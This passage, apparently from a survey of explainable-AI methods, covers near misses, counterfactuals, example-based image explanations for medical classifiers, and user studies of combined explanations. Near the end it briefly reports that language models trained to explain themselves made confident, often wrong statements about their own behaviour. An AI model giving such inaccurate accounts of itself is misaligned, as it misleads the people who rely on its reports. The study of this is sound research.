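The concept itself may still be wrong. Suppose the program had learned a rule that was too narrow because it also required C, the person in the middle, to be male. Alan is the father of Kate's mother, Charlie, so under this rule he would not be Kate's grandfather. A near miss that changed the sex of the person in the middle would expose the mistake by giving the explanation "Alan is not Kate's grandfather, because Charlie is female." But for a rule like this, GenME's settings change only the grandfather's own sex, so it would never produce that near miss. The designer chose those settings from a correct understanding of families, and they hide this error in the learned rule.

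More can go wrong if the rule only approximates the model. Suppose the lender explains the approval of (50, 20) with "income above 40, debt at most 40" and looks for a near miss that breaks the debt condition. Three applicants on file have an income above 40 and a debt above 40:

| Applicant | Recent default | Model's prediction | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| (41, 44) | no | refuse | the score is 19, just too low |
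| (50, 44) | no | approve | the score is 28 |
| (50, 44) | yes | refuse | the default |

Only the first applicant shows that breaking the rule's condition can lead to a refusal. The second breaks the condition but still gets a loan. A program that checked candidates only against the rule, as GenME does, would wrongly present the second applicant as refused. Running the model on each candidate prevents this error. The second applicant is still worth showing, because their approval shows that the debt limit at an income of 50 is higher than 40.

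The third applicant is harder to deal with. The model refuses them, so they pass that check, but a reader would blame the debt when the real reason is the default. The program can detect this by reducing the debt to 20 and running the model again. The model still refuses the applicant, so debt alone can't explain the refusal. The same change to (41, 44) switches the prediction to approval, which confirms that debt made the difference.

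Near misses can't replace exceptions because, even with both checks, a search for people who break one condition will never find an exception such as the refused applicant with an income of 70 and no debt.

Numerical conditions are also difficult to handle. The opposite of "income above 40" covers every income up to 40, and counting changed names gives no reason to prefer an applicant with an income of 39 to one with an income of 5, so a lender would also need a measure of distance. Photographs have no list of conditions to reverse, so systems that explain image classifiers look for near misses by visual similarity instead.

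### One pair or several

A near miss and the case it resembles show only one place where the outcome changes. *Understanding on the Edge* (Akbarova, Dobslaw and Feldt, 2026) found that some people want to see more of the boundary. The study looked at how ordinary programs behave, not at the predictions of a trained classifier. Software testers look for similar inputs that make a program behave differently, because faults tend to cluster around such inputs. For example, an email address validator may accept an address with a single dot between two letters but reject the same address with two dots in a row.

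Akbarova and colleagues chose 20 such pairs from four small functions, which checked email addresses, converted byte counts into readable units, created dates and calculated body mass index. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model released in 2025, explained each pair in at most 150 characters. Fourteen practitioners and 13 researchers then rated the explanations on a five-point scale, without being told that a language model had written them. The average ratings were 3.8 for correctness and 3.7 for clarity, completeness and usefulness.

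Six of the respondents, three from each group, also gave interviews. They wanted more pairs close to the first one so that they could see how the output changed across the boundary. Akbarova and colleagues therefore recommend adding at least one more pair on either side. They tried this with a revised prompt for the byte-count function. The new explanation listed four consecutive inputs. The first two gave 999.9 and 1000.0 exabytes, and the next two both produced an error. Unlike a single pair, this list shows that the error continues past the boundary. But no participants rated the longer version, and the survey did not compare one pair with several, so the benefit of extra pairs is untested.

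One of the original explanations was wrong, and the pair beside it made the mistake easy to spot. The two inputs were the same day in the years 199 and 200, and the program returned "0199-08-05" and "0200-08-05". According to the explanation, the year in the output went from three digits to four. Respondents gave this explanation a median of 2 out of 5 for usefulness, and one pointed out that the year has four digits in both outputs.

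## Examples and counterexamples for medical images

A lender can explain an approval with "income above 40" because income is an entry in the applicant's record, but a photograph of a mole is a grid of pixels, with no such entries for a readable rule to use. *Black Box Explanation by Learning Image Exemplars in the Latent Feature Space* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2020) introduced ABELE (Adversarial Black box Explainer generating Latent Exemplars), which presents pictures instead. ABELE generates exemplars, artificial images similar to the input that should get the same prediction, and counter-exemplars, similar images that should get a different one. A counter-exemplar is roughly a counterfactual, although ABELE doesn't look for the smallest possible change.

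### How LORE finds a rule

ABELE still needs a rule to decide which images to generate. It finds one with a version of LORE (LOcal Rule-based Explanations), a method for tables that Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) described in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*. LORE first invents about a thousand records close to the input, half with the same prediction and half with a different one. It starts from copies of the input and, over ten rounds, swaps entries between records, replaces some entries at random and keeps the records with the best scores. For the half that should get a different prediction, the score of a record *z* is

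$$\mathrm{score}(z)=[f(z)\neq f(x)]+\big(1-d(x,z)\big)-[z=x],$$

where *f* is the model, *x* the input and *d* a distance between 0 and 1. Each square bracket counts as 1 if the statement inside it is true and as 0 otherwise. A record with a different prediction therefore always beats one with the same prediction, and a close record beats a distant one. The invented records end up crowded around the nearby part of the decision boundary.

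LORE then fits a decision tree to these records and the model's predictions for them. The path that the input follows through the tree becomes the rule. In one of the paper's examples, a model refuses a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800, and the rule is "age at most 25, clerk, income at most 900". Four other paths through the tree end in approval:

| Path to approval | Conditions the clerk fails |
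|---|---|
| age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | 1 |
| age above 17 and at most 25, another job | 1 |
| age above 25, another job, income at most 1,500 | 2 |
| age above 25, income above 1,500 | 2 |

LORE keeps the paths with the fewest failed conditions, here the first two, as counterfactual rules. Like GenME, it reverses as few conditions as possible, but it learns which reversals matter from the model's predictions, so no designer has to specify them.

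The rules describe the tree, though, and the tree only approximates the model. On a dataset of credit applicants, the trees scored 0.99 out of 1 for agreement with the model on the invented records, but they matched the model's prediction for the input being explained only 92.5% of the time. For the other inputs, the rule would explain an outcome that the model did not predict.

### From rules to pictures

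To apply this procedure to images, ABELE uses an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The encoder compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called latent features, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the list. A third network, the discriminator, scores how plausible a list is.

ABELE encodes the input as a list of numbers and uses LORE's search to generate variants of that list. It discards variants that the discriminator scores below 0.5, decodes the others and runs the classifier on the resulting images. It then fits a decision tree to the lists and the classifier's predictions, which yields a rule and some counter-rules. It generates new lists that satisfy the rule or a counter-rule and decodes them into exemplars and counter-exemplars. It also compares the exemplars with the input pixel by pixel to map the areas that can vary without changing the prediction.

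*Advancing Dermatological Diagnostics*, a journal article on ABELE's use for skin lesions, gives the rule for one image that the classifier labelled as an ordinary mole. The rule has six conditions, such as "feature 7 above −1.01" and "feature 99 at most 0.07". The counter-rule is that if feature 7 is −1.01 or less, the lesion is a basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer. Of 100 variants of the image, the classifier labelled 41 as moles, 26 as benign keratoses and 18 as basal cell carcinomas.

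Nobody knows what a latent feature such as feature 7 stands for, so the interface hides the rule and users have to work out its scope from the pictures. A counter-exemplar may have latent values close to the input's and break just one condition of the rule, yet still differ in colour, outline and size, because one latent feature can affect the whole image.

When images are simple, exemplars and counter-exemplars can show the scope of an explanation well. For a handwritten 9, one exemplar looked very much like a 4 but still had a closed loop at the top, while a counter-exemplar with a gap in the loop was classified as a 4. A reader can infer that the classifier relies on the loop.

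Guidotti and colleagues describe checking the final images with the discriminator, but not querying the classifier again. If the tree is wrong about one of these images, the user sees an exception to the rule and mistakes it for a confirmation. The skin-lesion interface avoids this problem for its counter-exemplar by choosing it from variants the classifier has already labelled.

Guidotti and colleagues did not test ABELE with people in the paper that introduced it. Instead, they tested its examples by giving each new image the label of the most similar example. With four or fewer examples, ABELE's worked better than those from MMD-critic and *k*-medoids, but with more than four, MMD-critic's worked better.

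### Getting the generator to work on skin

In *Exemplars and Counterexemplars Explanations for Image Classifiers, Targeting Skin Lesion Labeling*, Metta, Guidotti and colleagues (2023) adapted ABELE to a public collection of 25,331 photographs of skin lesions. Their classifier assigns each photograph to one of eight categories. It averaged 83.8% accuracy across the categories on held-out images from the collection, but 48.8% on the official test set, perhaps because that set also includes lesions that belong to none of the eight categories.

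A standard autoencoder failed on these photographs because of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a few kinds of output whatever the input. The team fixed most of this by training first on images of 7 × 7 pixels, then gradually adding layers until the networks could handle 224 × 224. They also added noise and penalised batches whose outputs were too alike. The final autoencoder compresses each photograph to 256 numbers.

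The rebuilt images were still less accurate for rare lesions, with an error of up to 0.24, compared with 0.08 for common ones. This matters because doctors are likely to need the most help with rare lesions.

### The survey

In *Explainable Deep Image Classifiers for Skin Lesion Diagnosis*, Metta, Beretta and colleagues (2021) tested the explanations in an online survey of 156 participants, 27% of whom had studied medicine or dermatology. In each of the ten questions, participants first saw an unlabelled photograph with two exemplars and two counter-exemplars, and chose between two diagnoses. They then saw a photograph with the classifier's label and rated their confidence in that label from 0 to 100, first without an explanation and then with one.

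On average, participants chose the right diagnosis 82% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Those with medical training were right 91% of the time, and people without specialised knowledge 79%. But everyone had explanations for this task, so the survey can't show whether the explanations improved accuracy. Participants may also have succeeded just by choosing the pair of pictures that looked more like the photograph, which requires no understanding of the classifier.

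The explanations raised participants' average confidence from 67.7 to 77.1. In the sixth question, the researchers deliberately showed a wrong label, supported by misleading exemplars and counter-exemplars. Participants were suspicious at first, with average confidence of 53.1, the lowest of any question. After they saw the explanation, their confidence in the wrong label rose by 22%, the largest increase in the survey. Metta and colleagues suggest that people reject wrong advice at first but accept it once further advice supports it. Low initial confidence also left more room for an increase, and one wrong label isn't enough to tell which account is right.

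Confidence before, during and after the wrong case developed as follows:

| Participants | Questions 1–5 | Question 6 (wrong) | Questions 7–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 68.8 | 60.0 | 66.7 |
| Medical experts | 78.0 | 56.2 | 64.0 |

The drop for the whole group was not statistically significant. The experts lost 14 points and did not regain them. Nobody had told them that the sixth label was wrong or that the last four were correct, so they probably noticed the error from their own knowledge and then became more sceptical of the system in general. Both groups found exemplars more helpful than counter-exemplars.

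### Retrieving real images

A program can also search its existing photographs for examples. In *Explaining Image Classifications with Near Misses, Near Hits and Prototypes*, Herchenbach, Müller and colleagues (2022) designed such a system for domain experts like doctors and quality engineers. They argue that highlighting the important pixels may help developers but is often not enough for these experts.

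Their system shows three kinds of real image next to the input. Prototypes, which it selects with MMD-critic's greedy search, represent the predicted class as a whole. Near hits are the training images most similar to the input within its class, and near misses are the most similar ones from the other class. Unlike Winston's near misses for arches, these don't have to break a particular condition.

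Herchenbach and colleagues ran their tests on two non-medical datasets, one of 1,100 photographs of cast metal parts, 681 of them with defects, and one of handwritten 1s and 7s. Small neural networks classified the metal parts with 96.8% accuracy and the digits with 99.7%. The researchers compared three measures of similarity, based on the raw pixels, a general-purpose image network, and the classifier's internal representation.

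The classifier's own representation gave the most informative examples. Its three prototypes of defective parts showed a blowhole, abrasions and a scratch, the three main defects in the data. Its near misses for a 7 were 1s with something like a corner at the top, while the general-purpose network soon returned plain strokes. The choice of representation made much less difference for near misses of metal parts.

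These near misses call for caution for two reasons. First, the same few images tended to come up for different inputs, because they are the members of one class that most resemble the other. This makes them more informative about the boundary between the classes than about the particular case. Second, the paper describes the labels of the retrieved images as the model's predictions in one place and as the true labels in another. If they are the true labels, the model may predict the same class for a near miss as for the input, in which case there may be no boundary between them.

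For their evaluation, Herchenbach and colleagues classified images by their nearest prototype and looked through random near hits and near misses. They planned a user study to compare the kinds of example with each other and with highlighted pixels.

### The model's limit or the generator's flaw

As with loan records, the nearest real photograph across the boundary may differ from the input in several ways, such as lighting and angle, while a generated image that differs less may not look like a real photograph. Suppose a counter-exemplar of a melanoma has a smudged edge and the classifier labels it benign. The classifier may associate soft edges with benign lesions, or the smudge may be an error in generating the image that no real lesion would have. ABELE's discriminator can't resolve this because it checks only the list of numbers that the image is generated from, not the image itself.

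In *Finding Patterns in Ambiguity*, Gomes, Teixeira and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to produce images near the decision boundary of a two-class classifier, and kept only those with low-confidence predictions. They then grouped these images by the classifier's internal representation and chose the most central member of each group as a prototype. These prototypes are typical boundary cases, and could show a developer which kinds of input the model classifies with low confidence.

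They tested this on pairs of similar digits and similar items of clothing. The filter removed an average of 86% of the 15,000 images generated for each task. The remaining images were also much less realistic. Their Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a set of generated images differs from real ones, was 250 points worse on average.

Gomes and colleagues trained a generator to confuse a classifier that separated 7s from 1s. All the prototypes lacked part of the 7's top bar. They suggest that the model has difficulty learning this feature, but erasing part of the bar is an easy way to confuse the classifier. The prototypes can't show whether people often write such 7s.

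### Distance to the boundary and support in the data

In *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior*, Gemou, Gamba and colleagues (2026) separate two quantities that determine whether a useful counterfactual exists. They work with the lists of numbers that large pretrained networks produce for images and texts, and train a simple linear classifier on top. The first quantity is the distance from an input *z* to the boundary with the second most likely class:

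$$d(z)\approx\frac{|g(z)|}{\lVert\nabla g(z)\rVert},$$

where *g* is the difference between the scores of the two classes and the denominator is how fast that difference changes. The loan applicant at (50, 20) has a score 20 above the minimum. The score changes by 1 for each unit of income and by −½ for each unit of debt, so the distance is 20/√1.25, or about 17.9, as before. The second quantity is local support, measured by the distance from *z* to its 20th nearest neighbour in the other class. If the lender had hardly any refused applicants with similar incomes and debts, the boundary would be just as close but the support would be weak.

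The researchers then moved each input step by step towards the other class, within a fixed radius, and recorded whether the prediction changed. For handwritten digits, two networks whose accuracies differed by one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the prediction changed. For chest X-rays with and without pneumonia, the gap was 27 points, with a similarly small difference in accuracy. X-rays also had more failed searches than the other data, and fewer changes that ended in a well-supported region.

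Distance to the boundary predicted success much better than accuracy did. This is partly inevitable, because a search can't cross a boundary outside its radius. Adding local support improved the predictions further on all the datasets, which is a more informative result. A short distance to the boundary doesn't guarantee that there are real cases on the other side.

Gemou and colleagues also retrained only the final linear classifier from different random starting points. Accuracy stayed almost the same, but the success rate varied widely. A hospital that retrained the last layer of its model could therefore get quite different counterfactuals for the same X-ray.

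The experiments changed lists of numbers and did not generate images. To illustrate where a search ended, the researchers retrieved the nearest real image of the other class, which they stress is not the counterfactual. A designer could show such an image beside a generated one. If the two look very different, the user has a reason to distrust the generated one.

### Tests with clinicians

Recent generators produce images realistic enough to fool specialists. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm to generate realistic and meaningful counterfactuals*, Ilanchezian, Boreiko and colleagues (2025) altered photographs of the retina so that a classifier for diabetic eye disease changed its prediction. Their generator is a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic images step by step. At each step, the classifier pushes the image towards the other class while a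 penalty keeps it close to the original.

Six ophthalmologists and four AI researchers saw sets of three photographs, two real and one generated with a diffusion model, and had up to 20 seconds to pick out the generated one. They found it 36% of the time, barely more than the 33% expected from guessing. When the image came from an older method without a diffusion model, the ophthalmologists found it 90% of the time. That method sometimes hid lesions under blood vessels that looked artificial. For cross-sectional scans of the retina, specialists could still identify the diffusion model's images more often than chance.

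In a second test, five ophthalmologists judged whether 20 real and 20 generated photographs showed disease that required a referral. They judged 81% of the real photographs and 78% of the generated ones correctly, so they could evidently interpret the added or removed lesions. However, the researchers had chosen only generated photographs that more than five participants in the first test had taken for real.

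Realistic images can still misrepresent how the classifier behaves. When the ordinary classifier alone guided the generator, the new lesions were often barely visible. Ilanchezian and colleagues therefore added guidance from a second classifier, trained to resist tiny misleading changes. This made the lesions clear, but the second classifier was less accurate. An ophthalmologist who sees those lesions could overestimate how much an image has to change before the ordinary classifier reverses its prediction. Neither test asked participants to predict the classifier's output.

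Choosing the strength of the penalty involves a similar compromise. A strong penalty preserved the patient's blood vessels but left traces of lesions in images that were supposed to look healthy. A weak penalty removed the lesions but also altered the vessels, an irrelevant difference that the reader could misinterpret.

Realism ratings also need real images for comparison. In *Healthy Counterfactual Generation via Diffusion Inpainting for Mammography Classification* (2026), an experienced radiologist rated mammograms without knowing which were generated. Real and generated mammograms both often scored only 2 or 3 out of 5, so a low score for a generated mammogram may partly reflect the quality of the original.

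*Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* describes a test closer to the purpose of an explanation. Three pathologists looked at sequences of tissue images that changed gradually from the original to the counterfactual, and ticked the features they saw at each end. Their answers show what changed along with the prediction, in terms doctors use, but they don't establish that doctors can use the images to find a classifier's faults. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) leaves for future work whether clinicians find its images useful for auditing models.

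## Four kinds of explanation combined and tested

A lender could give an applicant feature weights, a rule, a similar applicant who was refused and a typical approved customer together, in the hope that each makes up for what the others leave out. Hase and Bansal (2020) tested this idea in *Evaluating Explainable AI* by measuring how well people predicted a model's outputs before and after seeing LIME's weights, an anchor, a path across the decision boundary, a prototype, or all four. One model predicted whether excerpts from film reviews were positive, and the other whether people in census data earned more than $50,000 a year.

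### A path across the boundary

Hase and Bansal knew of no method for tracing such paths for text and table classifiers, so they wrote a simple one. It makes 10,000 altered copies of the input and keeps those that get the opposite prediction. From these it picks the copy with the fewest changed words or entries, breaking ties by closeness to the original in the network's internal representation. It then applies the changes one at a time, always choosing the remaining change that moves the evidence margin least. The evidence margin is the score for the positive class minus the score for the negative class. The user sees at most the last four steps, each with its margin.

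For the loan applicant at (50, 20), let the margin be the score minus 20, so it starts at 20. Suppose the model approves every sampled copy with a single change, and the program selects the refused applicant at (35, 40). Raising the debt would lower the margin by 10 points and lowering the income would lower it by 15, so the path changes the debt first, and the margin goes from 20 to 10 to −5. The prediction flips when the income changes, but in the opposite order it would flip when the debt changes. A reader who saw only the first order could easily conclude that income was decisive.

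### A network that classifies by prototypes

Unlike the other methods, a prototype network is itself a classifier. It makes predictions by comparing the input with prototypes learned in training. The best-known example is ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2019 for photographs. Its prototypes correspond to parts of images, and heat maps show where a photograph matches them.

Hase and Bansal adapted the idea to text and tables. Their score for class *c* is

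$$f(x)_c=\max_{p\in P_c}\ \exp\!\big(-\lVert g(x)-p\rVert^2\big),$$

where *g* is a neural network that turns the input into a list of numbers and *P<sub>c</sub>* is the set of prototypes for the class, 40 for reviews and 20 for census records. The input gets the class of its nearest prototype. ProtoPNet doesn't reduce a class to its single best match in this way, but doing so keeps the explanation short.

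Suppose *g* just divides income and debt by ten, and the only prototypes are the typical approved customer at (55, 18) and the typical refused one at (45, 90). The applicant at (50, 20) scores exp(−0.29), or 0.75, for approval and almost zero for refusal. But this network would also approve the applicant at (41, 44), who is nearer to the approved prototype, even though the lender's own model refuses that applicant. Prototypes from one model can therefore be a poor guide to another.

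Users saw the nearest prototype, the class score and up to six of the features that contributed most to the match. They did not see the nearest prototype of the other class, which would have given them some idea of where the prediction changes. Explanations of networks that add up many similarities leave out even more. In *Proto-lm*, Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour (2023) built such a network on top of language models, using as many as 1,400 prototypes, and showed people the five most similar. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (2025) instead computes explanations that guarantee the prediction.

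The combined display contained LIME's five weights and their total, the anchor, the end point of the boundary path and the nearest prototype. It left out the path's intermediate steps. The prototypes came from a network that shared the explained model's internal layers but had its own final layer, so the two networks could make different predictions, as the two loan models do for (41, 44). The program chose each part separately and didn't check the boundary example or the prototype against the anchor's rule, so the display would include an exception to the rule only by chance.

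### Two tests and four controls

In the test on new inputs, students studied 16 examples with the model's predictions, then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 other inputs without looking back at the examples. They studied the same 16 examples again, this time with explanations, and repeated the predictions. In the test on altered inputs, they saw up to 32 inputs with the model's predictions and predicted the model's output for a slightly changed version of each. They did this first without explanations and then with explanations of the original inputs.

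Earlier studies lacked some or all of four controls that Hase and Bansal used. They never explained the inputs on which students had to predict the model's output, because an explanation often reveals that output. They compared students' accuracy after seeing examples with explanations to their accuracy after seeing the same examples without explanations. They chose inputs so that the model was wrong as often as right, so students who always gave the true answer would score 50%. They also required an answer to every question. In the study of anchors by Ribeiro and colleagues, students could abstain, which favoured rules that apply to few cases.

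No group repeated a test without explanations, so part of any improvement could come from practice or from seeing the examples a second time.

### What the students gained

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. Hase and Bansal excluded three of them, and ten took a second test with different data and a different method. This gave 39 tests, about four for each pairing of method and dataset, and 2,166 responses. Without explanations, students were right about 70% of the time on new inputs and 63% on altered ones. The table gives the change in accuracy after explanations, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals. The first two columns split the responses by test, and the last two split them by dataset.

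| Explanation | New inputs | Altered inputs | Reviews | Census records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.7 ± 9.1 | +5.3 ± 10.6 | +1.0 ± 9.6 | +11.3 ± 8.8 |
| Anchor | +0.9 ± 10.5 | +5.7 ± 7.9 | +1.7 ± 9.4 | +5.0 ± 8.6 |
| Boundary path | −0.9 ± 11.9 | +2.5 ± 11.6 | −1.9 ± 13.3 | +5.3 ± 10.1 |
| Prototype | −2.6 ± 9.6 | +9.5 ± 8.6 | +3.7 ± 9.7 | +1.7 ± 10.1 |
| All four | −2.1 ± 8.5 | +7.4 ± 9.4 | +3.8 ± 11.1 | +0.3 ± 10.3 |

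Only two of the 20 results are statistically significant: LIME's gain on census records (*p* = .014) and the prototypes' gain on altered inputs (*p* = .032). Even these need some caution, since 20 tests of useless explanations would produce one significant result on average. Boundary paths had no clear effect anywhere.

The combination gained 7.4 points on altered inputs (*p* = .12) and lost 2.1 on new ones (*p* = .62). The true effect could plausibly range from a loss of 2 points to a gain of 17 on altered inputs, and from a loss of 11 to a gain of 6 on new ones. A ten-point gain on altered inputs would be very welcome to a designer, but the study neither shows one nor rules it out. The combination's result on altered inputs is also too close to the prototypes' to tell whether the other three explanations helped or hurt. Halving the width of these intervals would take roughly four times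 as much data.

Hase and Bansal suggest that prototypes may help only when people can see them next to the input in question. In the test on new inputs, students had to remember what they had learned from the examples, and some said this was difficult.

### The bittersweet film

Individual questions give a better idea of why explanations helped or failed. One review read "Pretty much sucks, but has a funny moment or two", and the model rated it positive. In the altered version, "sucks" became "bothers" and a few other words changed, but the model's prediction stayed positive. The nearest prototype was a review of a film that "isn't a great movie, but it's a perfectly acceptable widget". Like both versions of the review, it follows a complaint with a concession. LIME gave most of the weight to "funny" and "moment", which hadn't changed. With one of these two explanations, five of six answers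 were correct, up from three of six.

No explanation helped students with another review, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events". The model rated this positive too, but switched to negative when "bittersweet" became "teary", "rich" became "vibrant" and "human" became "devoid". After seeing explanations, students gave the right answer 7 times out of 13, about as often as they would have by guessing.

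The anchor was the single word "bittersweet", so the rule did not apply to the altered review, which no longer contained it. LIME's linear model was misleading. Its baseline was 0.91 and none of its five words had a weight above 0.04, so removing all of them would have left its prediction positive. The prototype was a favourable review of a different film, with no words marked as important.

The boundary example, "A sappy film, simple in link but unique with human events", should have been the most useful because the model predicted it was negative. A student might have reasoned that "sappy" is close to "teary" and guessed correctly. But the example also changed "form" and "rich", and the student couldn't tell from the sentence which of the three changes mattered. The full path would at least have listed the margin after each change, but the combined display omitted those margins.

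The four explanations therefore did not make up for one another's gaps. Students needed to know what the model did when only one word changed. The program searches for the fewest changes that reverse a prediction and returned three, so probably none of the single changes it sampled was enough to reverse it. Semi-factuals could have shown this, for example by including a version of the review that stayed positive when only "bittersweet" changed. The students would then have known to look for a combination of words.

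### Ratings and understanding

Students also rated, from 1 to 7, how well each explanation revealed the reasons for the model's prediction. The combination averaged 4.5 for reviews and 5.1 for census records, second to LIME in both cases. Prototypes got the lowest rating for census records, 4.2.

Hase and Bansal found no sign that people made more correct predictions after explanations they rated highly, as would be expected if people could tell which explanations helped them. For reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points, and the range for census records was almost the same. A weak relationship is still possible, but ratings would be a poor substitute for a prediction test.

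Combined displays may feel convincing because people take the extra explanations as confirmation of a favourite, as in the interviews by Xuan and colleagues.

Other experiments found the same gap with single explanations. In *Features of Explainability* (2022), 127 volunteers predicted the decisions of a simple system. Counterfactual explanations made their predictions more accurate than no explanation did, but no more accurate than causal explanations did. The volunteers were still more satisfied with the counterfactuals and trusted them more. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024), people predicted the detector's output 13% worse after seeing LIME's explanations than before (*p* = .006), yet LIME got the best usefulness ratings of the three methods in the study. Performance did not change significantly with SHAP or Anchors.

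### Later tests with people

Later studies have reported clearer benefits from combined explanations, but they relaxed some of Hase and Bansal's controls. *Relevant Irrelevance* (Mertes, Huber and colleagues, 2024) paired counterfactuals with alterfactuals, which change the input as much as possible while keeping the model's prediction and the input's distance from the decision boundary the same. An alterfactual is meant to show which features are irrelevant, such as the colour of a shoe to a classifier that distinguishes ankle boots from sneakers. Mertes and colleagues acknowledge that the definition doesn't guarantee this. In the loan model, an applicant at (90, 100) is as far from the sloping boundary as the one at (50, 20), though both income and debt affect the prediction.

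They divided 131 people into four groups, which saw counterfactuals, alterfactuals, both or neither. They then asked everyone to predict the classifier's output for eight shoes. The group with both did almost one standard deviation better than the group with neither, and also did better than the group with counterfactuals alone. It did not do significantly better than the group with alterfactuals alone. Satisfaction was practically the same in all three groups that saw explanations.

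However, participants saw explanations for the same shoes whose class they had to predict. If the counterfactual for a shoe looks like a sneaker, the classifier must have called the original a boot. Participants may have learned to infer the answer from the pictures without learning anything about the classifier that would help with another shoe. The groups did not differ in how well they understood which features mattered to the classifier.

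Xie and colleagues' test of prototypes has the same weakness. Three online workers reproduced 90% of the model's outputs on short film reviews with prototypes and 87.3% with LIME, a difference of about four answers in 150. With randomly chosen prototypes, they reproduced only 42.3%. Most people can judge the tone of a film review unaided, so the workers were probably following the prototypes rather than the text. The model was right about 97% of the time, so anyone who knew the true answers would have scored very well.

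*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways of presenting a combination of explanations. For a model that predicted incomes, the system offered LIME's weights, counterfactuals, anchors, the effects of changing one feature and some statistics about the data. One group got everything in a single report. The other chose from a list of questions, such as what "scope of change" would leave the prediction the same, which the system answered with an anchor. The two groups predicted the model's outputs about equally well beforehand, but the group that chose its own questions did better afterwards (*p* = .004). Many people who had read the report didn't change their predictions at all.

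This suggests that Hase and Bansal's combination might have worked better if students had been free to explore it. But every participant had explanations, so the experiment can't show how much either format adds to seeing the model's predictions alone. Mindlin and colleagues also analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded some people, including those who justified their final answers with a feature the model did not use, and excluding these confused participants could distort the comparison. *Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (2026), a report on research in progress, still treats the benefit of conversation as an open question.

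Here too, people's ratings did not match their understanding. The two groups felt they understood the model equally well. Those who improved most had asked especially often what would happen if a single feature changed, yet they rated the answers to that question as the least useful. Such answers are close to the semi-factuals and near misses that the bittersweet review called for. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) goes further by letting people edit a text themselves and watch the prediction change, partly because so many earlier prediction tests had negative results.

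### Language models in place of people

Since tests with people are expensive, researchers increasingly ask a language model to predict another model's outputs, with and without explanations. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested both people and language models as predictors. A language model gave reasons for its answers to yes-or-no questions, and the predictors had to predict its answers to altered questions. Explanations raised the accuracy of 28 volunteers from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct answers in 700, while their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5. In the wider experiment with language models as predictors, accuracy rose by about 30 points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. On the questions that people also answered, the language model agreed with them only about 60% of the time, where chance agreement would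 be 50%. A large gain for a language model is therefore little evidence that explanations help people.

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, uses a language model to test a small combination of explanations. GPT-5-mini predicted how three smaller models would answer a second question about a passage, given an explanation of their answer to the first. Naming the sentence that most influenced the first answer improved GPT-5-mini's predictions by 10 to 17 points. Adding the most influential words within that sentence made the explanation less useful, at least to GPT-5-mini, and reduced the gain to 8 to 9 points. The words alone had almost no effect.

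Step-by-step reasoning helped most, improving predictions by 18 to 24 points. But reasoning from Llama, one of the three models, also improved predictions of the other two by an average of 18 points, compared with 24 for Llama itself. About three-quarters of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage, which would help in predicting any competent model.

Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, examined this problem in text classification. They balanced correct and incorrect predictions, as Hase and Bansal had, so always guessing the true label would score 50%. On several datasets, language models that were told nothing about the classifier except its class names scored over 70%, which required reproducing at least 40% of its mistakes. Explanations usually improved these scores little, though they helped more with hard distinctions,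 such as between anger and annoyance.

Replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_1" prevents this shortcut but allows another. Poché and colleagues created an explanation that revealed only which real class each label stood for, and it outscored all the genuine explanations in the comparison. They recommend including such a baseline in every test like this, along with more of the classifier's errors and harder tasks.

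They tested language models of at most 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, but a more capable predictor doesn't necessarily solve the problem. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) used five predictors, from the small Gemma-3-12B to Anthropic's much stronger Opus 4.8, to test explanations of unusual behaviour by two language models. The models' ordinary explanations didn't help the predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped the weaker predictors but made the stronger ones less accurate, because the new explanations contained specific, confident statements, often wrong, about what would change the models' behaviour.

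## Whether examples help people catch wrong predictions

Someone who can predict a model's output may still not know when that output is wrong. A loan officer reviewing a model's approvals has to let most of them stand but overrule those for people who won't repay. Accepting a wrong prediction is called overreliance. Explanations can make overreliance worse, as in the skin-lesion survey, where misleading pictures raised people's confidence in a false label.

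Examples could help people catch a wrong prediction or lead them to accept it, depending on which examples they see. Suppose the model approves an applicant at (41, 40) who will default. The nearest approved customers on file, at (42, 39) and (43, 42), look almost the same as the applicant, so an officer who sees them will probably let the approval stand. The typical approved customer, at (55, 18), earns more and owes less than half as much, which gives an officer who sees that example a reason to look again.

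But the officer would have the same reason if this applicant were going to repay. Comparing the applicant with the typical customer shows that the case is unusual, which is only weak evidence of a mistake. Knowing how the neighbours' loans turned out would help more. If the model approved the neighbours at (42, 39) and (43, 42) and both defaulted, it has been wrong about similar applicants.

### Early evidence that examples persuade

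In *Evaluating XAI*, van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues (2021) compared rules with examples as explanations of advice about insulin. Forty-five people imagined they had type 1 diabetes and had to choose a higher or lower dose than usual. A fictitious system advised them based on factors such as exercise, alcohol and temperature. One group saw only the advice. Another also saw a rule with the threshold at which the advice would change. A third saw two similar past situations, one on each side of that threshold.

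The system was wrong a third of the time because some of its thresholds were wrong. For example, the correct dose was higher at temperatures above 26 °C, but the system raised the dose only above 31 °C. Participants first made 18 practice decisions with feedback, which gave them a chance to discover such errors. They then made 30 decisions that counted.

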